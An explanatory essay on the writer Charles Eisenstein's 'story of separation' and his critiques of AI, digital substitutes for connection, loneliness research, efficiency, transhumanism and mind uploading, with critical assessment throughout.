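# Charles Eisenstein on transhumanism, digital life and virtual substitutes for the real

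## Who Eisenstein is and what the story of separation says

Charles Eisenstein is an American essayist and public speaker who writes about money, ecology, technology and the beliefs he thinks underlie modern civilization. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about artificial intelligence. His main complaint about digital life is that technology takes away ways of being together and then offers replacements that ease the need for connection for a while without meeting it. This complaint comes from an older and much broader theory, which he calls the story of separation. In his essays on AI, he mostly takes that theory for granted.

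According to The Great Simplification's *The Collapse of Our Mythology*, the web page of a 2026 podcast episode, Eisenstein earned a degree in mathematics and philosophy from Yale in 1989, spent about a decade translating between Chinese and English, then turned to writing and speaking full-time. He went to Taiwan straight after college. In Kosmos Journal's *Searching for a more beautiful world, with Charles Eisenstein*, an email interview with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, he said he moved because he felt like an alien in his own country and had no ambition for the usual career. He credits Taoism, psychedelic drugs and the Chinese language with loosening his ideas of what is real. He argued that alphabetic words consist of meaningless letters, much as the world of modern physics consists of meaningless particles, whereas the smallest written units in Chinese already carry meaning.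 The comparison is loose, since spoken Chinese builds its words from meaningless sounds like any other language, but it is typical of his reasoning, which relies on analogies between distant fields more often than on proof.

Eisenstein set out his whole theory in *The Ascent of Humanity* (2007) while teaching at Penn State. His later books apply it to money (*Sacred Economics*, 2011), personal and social change (*The More Beautiful World Our Hearts Know Is Possible*, 2013), the environment (*Climate: A New Story*, 2018) and the Covid-19 pandemic (*The Coronation*). He has also written speeches for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the vaccine critic who became US health secretary in 2025. He described himself to Hunt as a generalist and a layperson, and *The Ascent of Humanity* as not primarily a work of scholarship.

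### The separate self and its opposite

The story of separation is Eisenstein's name for the belief that each person is an isolated self, set against other selves and an indifferent nature. He finds this self in Descartes's thinking "I", in the self-interested actor of economics, and in the organism that competes for resources in Darwinian biology. If the self ends at the skin and the rest of the world consists of particles moved by impersonal forces, then more for one person means less for another, and it makes sense to control as much of the world as possible.

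Few people would put their beliefs that way. Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, objected in the 2026 interview that a farmer down the road has never heard of economic man. Eisenstein replied that for most people the story is implicit, and that institutions keep enforcing it after belief in it has faded. He illustrates this with a game of musical chairs with 150 players and 140 chairs, in which the children of anyone left standing go hungry. An economist watching the game sees rational self-interest, and a biologist sees the work of genes. A politician is glad to be there to make rules, and a priest decides to ask the players to be nicer. None of them notices that the shortage of chairs produces the behaviour they take for human nature.

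In Eisenstein's account, money works like this game. Banks create it as interest-bearing debt, so there is always more debt than money, and borrowers must compete for it while the economy keeps growing to supply more. That last step is open to dispute, because interest that a lender spends goes back into circulation and can pay off other debts. A gap between total debt and total money therefore does not by itself leave anybody short. The general point about rules and behaviour still holds, since it does not depend on how banks work.

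Eisenstein cited a poll he gave his Penn State students every semester as evidence that the story shapes ordinary choices. Between 70 and 90 percent said they were there to get a degree and so a good job, while 2 to 5 percent chose a thirst for knowledge. He read the result as a sign of survival anxiety, but a question with four fixed answers is weak evidence for that, and students can want a good job without fearing for their lives.

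Eisenstein contrasts separation with interbeing, a Buddhist term that the Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh popularized in the West. Interbeing is a stronger claim than interconnectedness. Connected things could exist before they form relationships, but on this view each being depends on others to exist at all.

The fireflies are his most concrete case. In the summer of 2026 none appeared where he lives in Rhode Island. Their absence had no effect on him that anyone could measure, he told The Great Simplification, and certainly none on his income, yet he felt much poorer. He does not argue that people will die if the insects or the whales do. The claim is that something in a person dies each time, and that people who grow up without fireflies will not even know what they are missing. (Hagens mentioned that Minnesota had just had an excellent year for them.)

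The feeling is easy to recognize, but it is not evidence for one story over the other, because a perfectly separate self could also love fireflies and grieve for them. When Hagens asked whether everyone who noticed such a loss would feel it, Eisenstein said yes, apart from a few psychopathic people, then added that the loss comes to seem normal. That addition makes the claim hard to test, because grief can then be taken as support for interbeing and its absence as a sign of how much has already gone. His account of loneliness and its remedies has the same problem.

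### From measuring to control

Separation leads to measurement. If nature has no purposes of its own, there is nothing in it to listen to or cooperate with, only forces to predict and redirect, and prediction needs numbers. Eisenstein describes two ambitions that feed each other, a Scientific Program of complete understanding and a Technological Program of complete control. Science makes better machines possible. The machines give scientists finer instruments, and their success persuades people that the science is true. The expected result is a humanity free of disease, labour, ageing and perhaps the body itself, which Eisenstein compares to the Christian heaven, with technology as saviour. He concedes that the futurists he quotes are marginal and that philosophers of science have long thought perfect knowledge impossible, but he is criticising popular expectations, which he thinks have not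 caught up.

In the 2026 interview, Eisenstein traced the ideal to Galileo, Descartes, Newton and Hume, attributing to them the view that whatever cannot be measured is not real. That view fits Descartes badly, because he held that the mind is real but has no extension in space. Eisenstein acknowledges this in his own first book, where he describes the Cartesian self as a non-material soul. The view fits some later scientific thinking better than it fits the founders.

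The argument depends only on the weaker point that measuring steers attention. Eisenstein says people measure what is easy or profitable to measure, and tend to avoid measuring what would embarrass those who pay for it. Nobody thinks to count some things, and others, he holds, have no quantity at all. In *Machines Will Not Replace Us*, he applies this to efficiency, which is output per hour or per dollar and so requires an output that somebody can count. A society that organizes itself around efficiency will get more of the countable things and lose the others without noticing. He makes the same complaint about climate policy focused only on carbon.

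Eisenstein told Hagens that numbers extend the senses and help people grasp complicated chains of cause and effect. But when Hagens proposed measuring the returns on friendship or on healed ecosystems, Eisenstein declined and said he would rather people attend to such things and enjoy them. Hunt put to him the figures that the psychologist Steven Pinker collects on falling violence, longer lives and fewer deaths in childbirth. Eisenstein's reply in Kosmos Journal was partly that such measures reflect the values of the culture that chose them, and that a longer life may end in a lonely nursing home. That raises a fair question about what the extra years are like, but it is a much weaker answer to the figures on dying mothers and children, because people hardly need a modern Western outlook to value preventing those deaths.

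### Why technology is not a fall from grace

Eisenstein is a critic of control, and several writers he admires want less technology. Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, in which a gorilla teaches a human pupil about "takers" and "leavers", presents civilization as a departure from an earlier harmony with nature. John Zerzan, an anarchist who opposes civilization as such, calls it a "monstrously wrong turn". Eisenstein says that *Ishmael* helped form him and that *The Ascent of Humanity* was partly an answer to it and to Zerzan.

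Eisenstein began by searching for the moment when things went wrong. Makers of stone tools were already treating their surroundings as material to manipulate long before farming, which usually gets the blame. Fire divides a domestic circle from the wild, and language sets the speaker apart from the thing named. Eisenstein notes that the earliest members of the human genus were making tools 2.4 million years ago, and that human hands, jaws and digestion have since evolved around tools and cooked food, so there never was a human being without technology. He then traces separation back beyond humans. Crows in New Caledonia shape leaves into blades. Every living cell keeps its inside different from its outside by drawing on its environment, and cells with a nucleus shut away the genetic material that bacteria exchange freely. Separation in this sense is a matter of degree and has existed as long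 as life has.

From this he concludes that separation was an inevitable process with a purpose, not a blunder. It leads through the present crises to what he calls an Age of Reunion, in which people keep the gifts of hand and mind but no longer use them to dominate. When Hagens pressed him on the purpose, he answered in one sentence about contributing to the unfolding of life and beauty, and said that asking the question mattered more for now.

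The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The evidence from tools and cells makes it hard to date the fall, though Zerzan, who has also written against language and number, could accept the long history and still call the result a disaster. None of the evidence shows that the process has a purpose, since a process can be gradual, and even inevitable, without having one. Eisenstein presents the claim of purpose as metaphysics.

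It still matters in practice, because it is why he does not ask people to give up their machines. Instead, he looks for "technologies of Reunion", which work with living things rather than by force. For example, a farmer can support the life of the soil rather than regulate every component of it. He told The Great Simplification, "I use AI all the time," called AI the most profound invention since the printing press, and said that nobody really knows yet what its use is.

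Eisenstein used to think that ecological and energy limits would end the age of control. In the same interview, he said that he no longer believes this, and that growth can continue while doing increasing harm to other life and to "our own souls". If no outside limit will stop it, people will have to choose to stop. His essays on AI are therefore more urgent than the 2007 book, in which he expected collapse.

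### The texts on digital life and AI

Eisenstein's writing on the subject runs from 2023 to 2026, in roughly this order.

- Eisenstein, in *On the cusp* (spring 2023), joined a long three-way conversation with Hunt and a healer who goes by the name Freely, about whether AI can have a good future, and promised an essay of his own.
- *From Homogeneity and Bedlam to Sense and Sensibility* (2023) is an early essay devoted to AI.
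- *Machines Will Not Replace Us*, on efficiency and on the needs that digital technology cannot meet, was out by 16 March 2024, the date of Eisenstein's *Audio Version of "Machines will not replace us"*.
- In *Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Eisenstein asks what happens to mental skills that people hand over to machines, and warns that AI will entrench conventional thinking. He places the essay ninety years after its model, Walter Benjamin's 1935 essay on art and mass reproduction, which makes it a work of 2025.
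- Eisenstein, in *The Staggering Implications of Non-Deterministic AI (Part 1)*, treats chatbots as instruments of divination.
- *Virtual Intelligence* came after that. Eisenstein begins with the difference between a live concert and a recording, and goes on to chatbots that imitate understanding.
- The interview with Hagens, which came out in September 2026, connects the AI essays with the older theory.

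### Criticism

The sharpest public criticism of Eisenstein has concerned the pandemic. The hosts of *Conspirituality*, a podcast about the overlap between spiritual culture and conspiracy theories, are among those who have criticised his Covid essays. Eisenstein told Kosmos Journal that he had been saying the same things about medicine since 2007, in a section of his first book called "The War on Germs", and that they brought denunciation and cancellation only during the pandemic, even from the publisher that now carries the book. He hoped that his case would bear out a saying he credits to Schopenhauer, that people first ridicule a truth, then oppose it violently, then find it self-evident. His account defends his consistency but doesn't show that he was right, since false ideas also meet with ridicule and opposition.

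A wider worry is that Eisenstein is open to claims that scientists reject. In *Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, he regrets that chatbots dismiss ideas such as water memory, cold fusion, anti-gravity and a lost civilization before the Flood. He argues that nobody should assume every unorthodox idea is false. That is true, but it isn't evidence for these ideas. In the late 1980s, other laboratories tried and failed to repeat the famous results on water memory and cold fusion.

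In the divination essay, Eisenstein himself marks where he leaves accepted science. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, gives each possible next word or part of a word a probability, and the software then picks among the likeliest using a series of numbers that only look random. In Eisenstein's example, each number is multiplied by 5, 1 is added, and the remainder after dividing by 16 becomes the next number. Starting from 6, this always yields 15, 12, 13, 2 and so on. The starting value, or seed, may come from physical noise in the machine, which he traces to quantum events that no prior physical cause determines. His account up to this point is simplified but recognizable. He then proposes that consciousness, and not only human consciousness, can influence those events, so that some other being might speak through a chatbot by way of the seed. He believes one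 has answered him in a similar way for thirty years, through the coin tosses of the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination.

Eisenstein calls the research on minds influencing random-number devices large and persuasive, but most physicists and psychologists are not persuaded by it. For the rest of his argument, he claims only "experience and analogy, not hard science". His idea could be tested, though he reports no such trial. He says that consciousness cannot influence a chatbot set always to choose the most likely word. If he is right, people who don't know which setting they have should receive uncannily personal messages only from the random one.

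This essay is also in tension with the one that followed, *Virtual Intelligence*, in which Eisenstein tells lonely users that when a chatbot seems to understand them, no one is understanding them. The two essays do not flatly contradict each other, since both deny that the software itself is conscious. But anyone convinced by the first, in which a chatbot may carry the voice of an ancestor or a spirit, would have some reason to doubt the second's claim that no one is there to understand them.

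## How technology offers substitutes for connection

Eisenstein thinks debt-based money requires economic growth, which he argues comes from turning nature into goods and relationships into services. He told the podcast The Great Simplification that the basic business plan of the growth era is to find something people do for themselves or each other, and then "you take it away and you sell it back to them". His examples are childcare, cooking, house-building and the help neighbours gave after a misfortune, which insurance has replaced. When the host, Nate Hagens, suggested that thinking was next, Eisenstein agreed.

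People can buy back only part of what they had. A paid carer may look after a child as well as an aunt would, but hiring one doesn't maintain the family's ties with the aunt. The need for those ties remains, and people look for something to ease it. Eisenstein compares them to a thirsty person who has only ice cream, which helps for a moment but makes the thirst worse, and nobody can blame them for eating it. He likewise explains pornography as a substitute for unavailable intimacy, and shopping as a substitute for unavailable community. He therefore regards greed and self-indulgence as symptoms rather than causes. In *Machines Will Not Replace Us*, he extends the point to AI, arguing that chatbots can ease the need for intimacy, and generated pictures the need for beauty, "but only temporarily".

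Insurance is one case where this account is open to question. Neighbours can rebuild one burnt barn, but when a flood ruins a whole village, the helpers are ruined too. An insurer that spreads its risks over many places can still pay. Insurance therefore often meets the need for money after a disaster better than neighbours did, though it does not meet the need for people who turn up. "Take it away" is also a loaded description, because most of the unpaid cooking and childcare fell to women, and many were glad to hand some of it over. Still, once most households on a street have made that choice, fewer neighbours are around to help, and people who preferred the old arrangement lose it as well.

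### From the concert to the generated kitten

In *Virtual Intelligence*, Eisenstein compares real things with their copies to find what the copies lack. At a good concert, the band plays to that evening's audience and changes its playing in response, an exchange that a recording lacks. Company alone doesn't explain the difference, he argues, since a thousand people listening to an album through giant speakers would not be at a concert. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, because a band that runs through its set without noticing the audience leaves people a little disappointed. With synthesized music, he adds, no hand ever strummed the guitar, though somebody usually played the keyboard.

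Crickets are a different case, because they are not singing to anyone in the house. A recording of them loses information. Live crickets speed up and slow down with the temperature, sound different after rain, and fall silent when a person or animal comes near. A careful listener can learn from them what is happening outside, and can go out and find a cricket. In a recording of the Amazon, the listener hears a jaguar that isn't there, and Eisenstein says something in him holds back from such a recording, much as he is wary of internet scammers.

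Eisenstein applies the same reasoning to physical objects. He describes a bed sheet with a pattern of birds and ferns that a machine made in seconds and a weaver would have needed a very long time to make. Engineers designed the machine and other people ran it, but he knows none of them, and none of them made the sheet for him. The sheet may become precious as it wears and stains. A hand-knitted hat may be no warmer than a five-dollar one from Wal-Mart, but the knitter has come to know the wool and the work. Before industry, he says, people mostly made their own things or got them from someone they also knew in other ways, so ordinary objects tied them to a community.

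His last example is a video of a kitten batting a ping-pong ball. The viewer sees a kitten that is not in the room, although a real one did once bat a real ball. If the video is computer-generated, there never was a real kitten. A painted kitten isn't there either, but the painting is at least a unique object in the room.

Each of these copies loses something different. The concert recording loses the exchange with an audience, the recorded crickets lose their link to the weather outside, the sheet has no known maker, and the generated kitten has no original. The difference matters for a phone call, where the voice comes out of a device and the speaker may be a thousand miles away. The listener hears someone who is not there, as with the jaguar, but that person is speaking and responding to her now, as at the concert. Whether a call to a distant sister counts as connection or as a substitute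 depends on which of these matters more, and Eisenstein leaves that open.

Eisenstein's closing words in the 2026 interview support the concert's standard and even extend it. Speaking in August to people who would hear him later, he invited them to notice a feeling that he was speaking to them personally. He called the feeling irrational and said broadcasting had made people rightly cynical about it, but he still hoped they would feel a connection. If a recording can carry a connection, it differs from a live meeting only in degree.

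### Benjamin's aura

Eisenstein takes much of this from a 1935 essay by the German critic Walter Benjamin. Benjamin used the word "aura" for what a reproduction of an artwork lacks. A painting exists in one place, ages, and passes from owner to owner, and its authenticity depends on that history. A photograph of it can be anywhere and has no such history. Film goes further, because an editor joins many takes into a scene that never happened as the audience sees it.

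In *Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Eisenstein extends the idea to factory goods and generated images. He argues that factory goods also lack an aura, since they are interchangeable and show no trace of where they came from. This is close to Marx's complaint that a commodity hides the labour behind it. Generated images lose even the thin connection to reality that film kept in 1935, when the camera still recorded real actors.

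Eisenstein disagrees with Benjamin about whether the loss is good. Benjamin, writing as a Marxist, thought reproduction would break the hold of tradition, and he connected that break with the mass movements of the time. He called film's destructive side "cathartic". Ninety years later, Eisenstein sees no liberation in it. He argues that people cut off from tradition and from physical things have become easier to manipulate, because their beliefs can change as readily as the images they see. Benjamin also approved of reproduction because it can meet viewers or listeners in their own situation, so that someone who will never get to Florence can see the painting. Eisenstein quotes this reason but doesn't answer it.

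### De-realization

Eisenstein also claims that copies change the people who live among them. Sight and hearing normally tell people where they are. When most of what they see and hear isn't physically present, they learn to distance themselves from their senses, and in time they feel that they may not really be here either. He calls this "de-realization" and describes it as a vague sense of phoniness rather than an explicit thought. Psychiatrists use the word for a symptom in which a person's surroundings seem unreal, but Eisenstein means something milder and much more common, which he says he sometimes feels himself.

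He offers little other evidence. He notes that J. D. Salinger was already writing about phoniness some seventy years ago, and argues that mass-produced goods and scripted social roles had prepared the way. The example could equally be evidence that people complain of phoniness whatever the technology.

Eisenstein's political claim is that viewers now discount real atrocities. Most violence on screens is fiction, and anyone who took every gun battle as real would be a nervous wreck, so people learn not to react. They then fail to react to footage of actual crimes, which looks the same. Generated video gives them another reason not to react, since the footage may be fake. The point about generated video is more convincing than the one about numbness, because it is now often reasonable to doubt a video's origin. The claim about numbness has some large exceptions. In 2020, a bystander's phone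 video of a police officer killing George Floyd led to street protests in many countries. People have also ignored distant atrocities that they only read about, so indifference to filmed ones does not by itself show that screens are to blame.

### Loneliness and time together

The mechanism combines the claims that technology removed a connection people once had, that the substitute does not satisfy them, and that the substitute makes them want connection more. Each could be true without the others. Most of the recent evidence is about social media, which, unlike chatbots, usually involves interacting with other people.

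People in the United States are spending less time together. Using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Pandey (2026) reported in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that the average fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over twenty years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. The overall average was 41 minutes in 2015, according to Hayden (2026) in *Americans Socializing Less as Loneliness Continues to Rise*, so more of the decline came in the second decade. That decade also included the pandemic and a large shift to working from home, so the figures don't show how much of the decline phones caused. In Eisenstein's account, the loss began long before television, so the figures cover only the end of it.

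A European study, *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, 2026), comes closer to identifying a cause. It used surveys of nearly 200,000 people in 30 countries between 2016 and 2024. A simple comparison showed no significant link between hours online and wellbeing. But unhappy people may go online more or less than others, so the researchers also used regional differences in internet speed, reasoning that faster connections lead people to spend more time online whatever their mood. With this method, the estimated effect of internet use on wellbeing was strongly negative for Generation Z, moderately negative for millennials, near zero for Generation X and slightly positive for baby boomers. Generation Z and millennial women also reported the largest falls in how often they met friends, relatives or colleagues. The harm was greater for people with very active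 social lives, which the researchers interpret as a sign that time online displaced time together. The method assumes that speed affects wellbeing only through internet use, but regions that get fast connections may be changing in other ways too.

Technology alone does not easily explain the differences between countries in how young people rate their lives. According to the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2026 shows a complex global picture of social media* (2026), people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rate their lives almost one point lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than that age group did a decade ago. The average for young people in the rest of the world has risen, although their social media use is similar.

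Whether time online satisfies people seems to depend partly on what they do there. The World Happiness Report (2026) linked communicating and learning online to higher life satisfaction among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, and social media, gaming and browsing for fun to lower satisfaction. Very heavy use of any kind was also linked to lower satisfaction. Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere surveyed 1,632 British adults in their mid-twenties. Those who spent longer watching television, gaming or browsing were lonelier, but heavier users of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter were not. In *Time Out*, a December 2025 review of research on adolescents, three studies linked chatting or making friends online to less loneliness.

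These results fit the concert better than the crickets. Whether someone is responding seems to matter more than whether that person is in the room. *Online Social Support* (2026), a survey of 112 American adults with signs of depression, is consistent with this. The researchers expected people with little in-person support to make up for it online. Instead, those with more online support tended to have more in-person support too, and to be less lonely, so online support looked like an addition to in-person support rather than a replacement. The sample was small, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

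However, Baylor University researchers who analysed nine years of surveys of nearly 7,000 Dutch adults linked rising loneliness to active social media use as well as passive scrolling, according to the university's *Social Media's Double-Edged Sword*. The participants were around 50 on average at the start, according to PsyPost's *Social media may be trapping us in a cycle of loneliness*. The European study found little harm from the internet at that age, but it measured general wellbeing rather than loneliness.

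Eisenstein's claim that substitutes for connection deepen the want for it is the hardest to establish. He writes in *An unbelievable opportunity* that the more people live in digital reality, the lonelier they feel. A survey of 64,988 American college students shows that pattern (Ohio University, 2026). Loneliness was 23 percent more likely among those who used social media for 21 to 25 hours a week, and 38 percent more likely among the heaviest users, according to TUN's *Heavy Social Media Use Linked to Loneliness in U.S. College Students*. But lonely students may go online more. Eisenstein accepts this, and calls social media a symptom of separation, a response to it and a cause of it.

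Experiments that take the substitute away are a better test, and their results are modest. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* describes two older ones. Students who limited social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely than a control group, and people who deactivated Facebook before the US midterm elections spent more time on offline activities, including seeing family and friends. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reported a similar benefit for young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. However, *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled five trials and found an average reduction in loneliness of about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent interval that just included no effect (−0.24, interval −0.50 to 0.02). The one trial with a three-month follow-up found no lasting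 benefit.

Stricter limits on social media do not seem to work better. In *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth*, published in October 2026, young people who cut their use by at least half an hour a day for two weeks reported slightly more and better friendships. Those who cut their total to under half an hour a day did not. The University of Oxford reports that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day are better off than those who don't use it at all. If social media only increased the need for connection, these light users would not be better off than non-users.

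One explanation is that a person who quits alone does not get the old social life back, because everyone else is still online. Ozkok and colleagues found that internet use benefited people when few of their peers used social media and harmed them as social media became common. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes an experiment, not yet replicated, in which participants would have paid $28 to have everyone in their academic community, themselves included, off TikTok for a month. This is the best support for "take it away and sell it back", and it doesn't require any company to have planned the taking, because each person who joins to avoid missing out makes it harder for others to stay away.

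### Cheap goods and village life

Copies have also given people things they never had. Eisenstein includes operas and symphony orchestras in his list of the live music of a century or two ago, but most people then seldom or never heard an orchestra, so a recording did not replace one for them. He concedes that recorded music can bring joy and is better than no music at all, and objects only when it crowds out live music. "Cheap is better than nothing at all," he writes of goods, and many people suffer a poverty of quantity as well as the poverty of quality that concerns him. He blames the poverty of quantity on unfair distribution rather than real scarcity. That may be true now, when factories produce so much, but it cannot explain why cloth was expensive before power looms.

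Eisenstein is less cautious about traditional societies. He writes that even the richest people in money are poorer in most ways than a hunter-gatherer or a remote villager, and that visitors to peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Kogi of Colombia will confirm this. Visitors are poor witnesses, because they chose to go, expected to find something missing at home, and can leave. People who have lived both ways would be better witnesses, and very many of them have moved from villages to cities, though poverty drove some of them out. Close ties can also do harm that a visitor may not notice, since the neighbours who help after a fire can make life very hard for someone who marries someone they disapprove of. Eisenstein acknowledges that indigenous societies have faced blood feuds, warfare and ecological collapse, which he attributes to losing touch with the reality behind words and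 symbols. This explanation preserves his theory but makes village life a less reliable cure for that loss.

### Live gatherings, handmade things and work

Eisenstein wants people to give priority to live music and theatre, physical touch, gardening, manual skills, and objects that people make for each other, because these offer what copies lack. In *Machines Will Not Replace Us*, he says people should make and do things for others they know, who do the same for them. The aim is not mainly self-sufficiency, nor is it to copy a machine's output by slower means. His example is a friend, the majority shareholder of a billion-dollar company, who cooks breakfast for his grandfather every day and takes it to the nursing home himself. Eisenstein admits that someone working two jobs out of desperation cannot do this, and blames the economic system.

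*Traditional Social Sports Games and Mental Training for Smartphone Addiction* tested something close to this remedy in a small trial. One group of adolescents played traditional games in person and received mental training. They ended up less lonely than a control group and scored 3.2 points lower on a scale of smartphone addiction. The fall in loneliness accounted for about a third of the difference in addiction scores. This fits the ice cream comparison, since people who get water should want less ice cream. But the mental training may have caused some of the improvement, and the one-third estimate rests on a correlation within the trial.

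Eisenstein also proposed economic policies as part of the remedy, in a guest post he wrote while director of policy for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. He wanted government to support trade schools, buy more from local producers, rely less on cost-benefit analysis and reduce the role of finance in the economy. He pointed out that trades such as plumbing and carpentry are unusually satisfying and hard to automate, because no two jobs are the same. He did not reject mass production or the division of labour, and joked that nobody needs a smartphone handcrafted by a neighbour.

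Eisenstein concludes that mass unemployment is "by no means inevitable". If machines can never meet some human needs, there will always be work in meeting them, provided society values the results. His argument depends mostly on that condition, which is why he calls "Machines will not replace us" a declaration and not a prediction. People can need something and still not pay for it. When sound film arrived in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed most of the musicians who had accompanied silent films. Audiences kept coming, even though by his account they had lost something important. Much of the work he values most, such as feeding a grandparent or singing with friends, is also unpaid, so it could replace lost wages only if people needed less money to live.

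## Transhumanism, mind uploading and the metaverse

Eisenstein rejects the belief that "ultimately, numbers can capture everything", which he attributes to people who expect machines to meet every human need. He accepts in *Machines Will Not Replace Us* that if numbers could capture everything, a perfect simulation of intimacy, beauty and love would be possible.

Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology, takes the belief furthest. Its core argument, according to Farman (2022) in *Transhumanism*, is that the human mind reduces to information, which is more fundamental than the mind's biochemistry. Information can pass from one medium to another, so perhaps a mind can too. This reasoning underlies mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer.

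Eisenstein said on The Great Simplification that people who think this way expect even love to turn out to be a cascade of hormones, so that one day a test will show whether your partner loves you. In *Virtual Intelligence*, he connects "rational" with "ratio". He argues that saying A is to B as C is to D requires first removing whatever makes the four things unique, so numbers always leave something out.

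Eisenstein's argument about efficiency concerns numbers used as scores, while mind uploading depends on numbers used as code. A listener can't tell what a song sounds like from a score of nine out of ten, but a digital recording of it, which also consists only of numbers, can make someone cry. Even if scores leave out most of what matters, it doesn't follow that a code must leave it out too.

### What efficiency leaves out

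Travel is Eisenstein's best example of how efficiency crowds out whatever nobody counts. Cars and aircraft greatly increased the distance a person could cover in an hour, but a walker or rider passes through a succession of particular plants, smells and hills, while an air passenger sees little besides two airports. He says much the same about writing. Corrections on a typewriter are so laborious that he has to think a sentence through before he starts it, whereas on a computer he writes faster but thinks in shorter pieces.

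The argument works only where the uncounted thing competes with the counted one. An aeroplane passenger can't look at hedgerows, but a washing machine may free an afternoon to spend with a friend. Eisenstein answers that people have less time than ever despite centuries of time-saving inventions. In *The Ascent of Humanity*, he wrote that most researchers agreed American leisure had been falling since about 1973. But the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared time-use surveys from 1965 to 2003 and found that leisure had grown by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Eisenstein could reply that the hours are worth less than they were, though that is a different complaint from a shortage of time. The recent fall in the time Americans spend socializing gives this reply some support.

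### Visiting places while sitting still

Life on screens takes the air passenger's experience to its extreme. People "visit" websites and "surf" the web, Eisenstein writes, while their bodies stay where they are, so none of it meets "the embodied need to go, to travel, to risk, or to play". Virtual-reality headsets partly meet that need, since some games make players duck, swing and sweat. Risk is harder to supply, because a virtual cliff can frighten someone but falling off it does no harm. For a person who can't get out of bed, a virtual walk may be the only kind possible.

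Mind uploading would leave the body behind altogether. *The Desire to Upload* (2023) distinguishes it from two other ways transhumanists hope to lengthen life: slowing the effects of ageing and replacing the body with mechanical parts. Eisenstein calls uploading a hell, an "eternal ennui of pixels and bits" once the novelty has gone. He says Pink Floyd's song "Welcome to the Machine" still stirs him, but it would be the soundtrack to hell if he heard it a thousand times in endless permutations.

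Eisenstein doesn't address whether an uploaded copy could feel the boredom he warns about. It could suffer only if numbers had captured much of the mind, so if numbers can't capture a mind, the copy would feel nothing. The warning makes more sense as a picture of what living people risk as they spend more of their lives on screens.

In *The Ascent of Humanity*, Eisenstein describes boredom as what people feel when control succeeds. With nothing threatening them and nothing to do, they are left facing their separation from everything else. He thinks the concept of boredom arrived with industry around 1760, and cites an observation that Bedouins can sit for hours in the desert without getting bored. But in the fourth century Evagrius, a Christian monk in the Egyptian desert, described monks to whom the sun seemed barely to move and the day seemed fifty hours long. If boredom is that old, industry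 didn't create it, though people who lived forever might still get bored.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more careful version of the argument in 1973. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos alive for more than 300 years and she has become bored and cold. Williams argued that if a person's character stays fixed, she will eventually have done everything she could care about. If it keeps changing, she may always find something new to want, but it becomes unclear whether she is still the person who hoped to live for ever. His argument applies to endless life in a body as much as in a computer, but it gives no reason to refuse an extra century of life.

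In a passage quoted by The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Nick Bostrom, a leading philosopher of transhumanism, asks readers to imagine that they have just turned 170, feel stronger than ever, and have invented art forms that draw on mental capacities nobody has today. Eisenstein's reshuffled song doesn't describe this life, because Bostrom's posthuman isn't repeating old pleasures. Max More, who wrote the opening chapter of the anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013), also says that transhumanists seek continual improvement rather than a finished paradise. That weakens Eisenstein's comparison with Heaven. The comparison also doesn't address the strongest argument for the movement, which is that ageing causes most deaths in rich countries, usually after years of illness, and most people would want doctors to prevent that if they could.

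### The cabin and the uses of death

Eisenstein discusses a book his wife was reading, in which a dead son tells his mother that in the afterlife you can have a cabin in the woods just by thinking of it. Eisenstein asks in what sense the cabin would be yours. Nobody would have looked for the land, dug the foundation or measured the boards, so he would feel little attachment to it and would easily throw it away. He feels the same about bed sheets that appear in the driveway after a few clicks, and more so about songs and poems made by AI. He adds that people who don't know how their things were made find it easy to ignore the damage done in making them.

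The psychologists Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found something similar in experiments published in 2012. People who assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered about 63 percent more for it than others offered for a ready-made one. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish the job. This supports Eisenstein's point about effort, but it doesn't much help his case against digital things in particular. Players of the building game *Minecraft* spend months on castles that exist only as data, and they mind very much when someone wrecks them. The cabin example is an argument against getting things instantly, whether physical or digital.

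Loss is the other source of attachment he names. Relationships matter partly because they "always end in grief", and he told The Great Simplification that people who avoid grief are living in an illusion of permanence, while those who go through it learn how precious the remaining things are. Anyone can accept this without believing in an afterlife. It is less clear that the argument favours death at around 80, since people would still grieve if they lived to 170. In 2006 Bostrom and another philosopher, Toby Ord, proposed testing such arguments by asking people who think longer lives would be worse whether shorter ones would be better. Few people would say that dying at 40 makes love more precious.

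Eisenstein's remark that death is a "pre-programmed safeguard" does depend on the existence of souls. It comes from a psychedelic experience in which he felt himself clinging to a scrap of paper with his name on it. When it tore away, he concluded that his ordinary identity had been the unreal part. He believes that souls choose to enter this paler world to become attached to people and things, and that death ensures none of them is lost here permanently. Digital life feels to him like another step down, chosen with less wisdom, and an immortal upload would have no way back. A reader who doesn't believe in souls can keep only the small part of this that says nobody should enter a condition they can't leave, and an upload able to switch itself off would meet that requirement.

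### When the limits fail to arrive

In 2007, Eisenstein already listed downloading consciousness onto computers among technological dreams such as controlling the weather and colonizing space. The first chapter of *The Ascent of Humanity* places these dreams in a long series of overdue promises. Coal was supposed to bring an age of leisure but led to the eighty-hour week. The same hope was then attached to electricity and later to atomic power. In a 1954 speech, Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that atomic power would be "too cheap to meter". He also predicted much longer lives.

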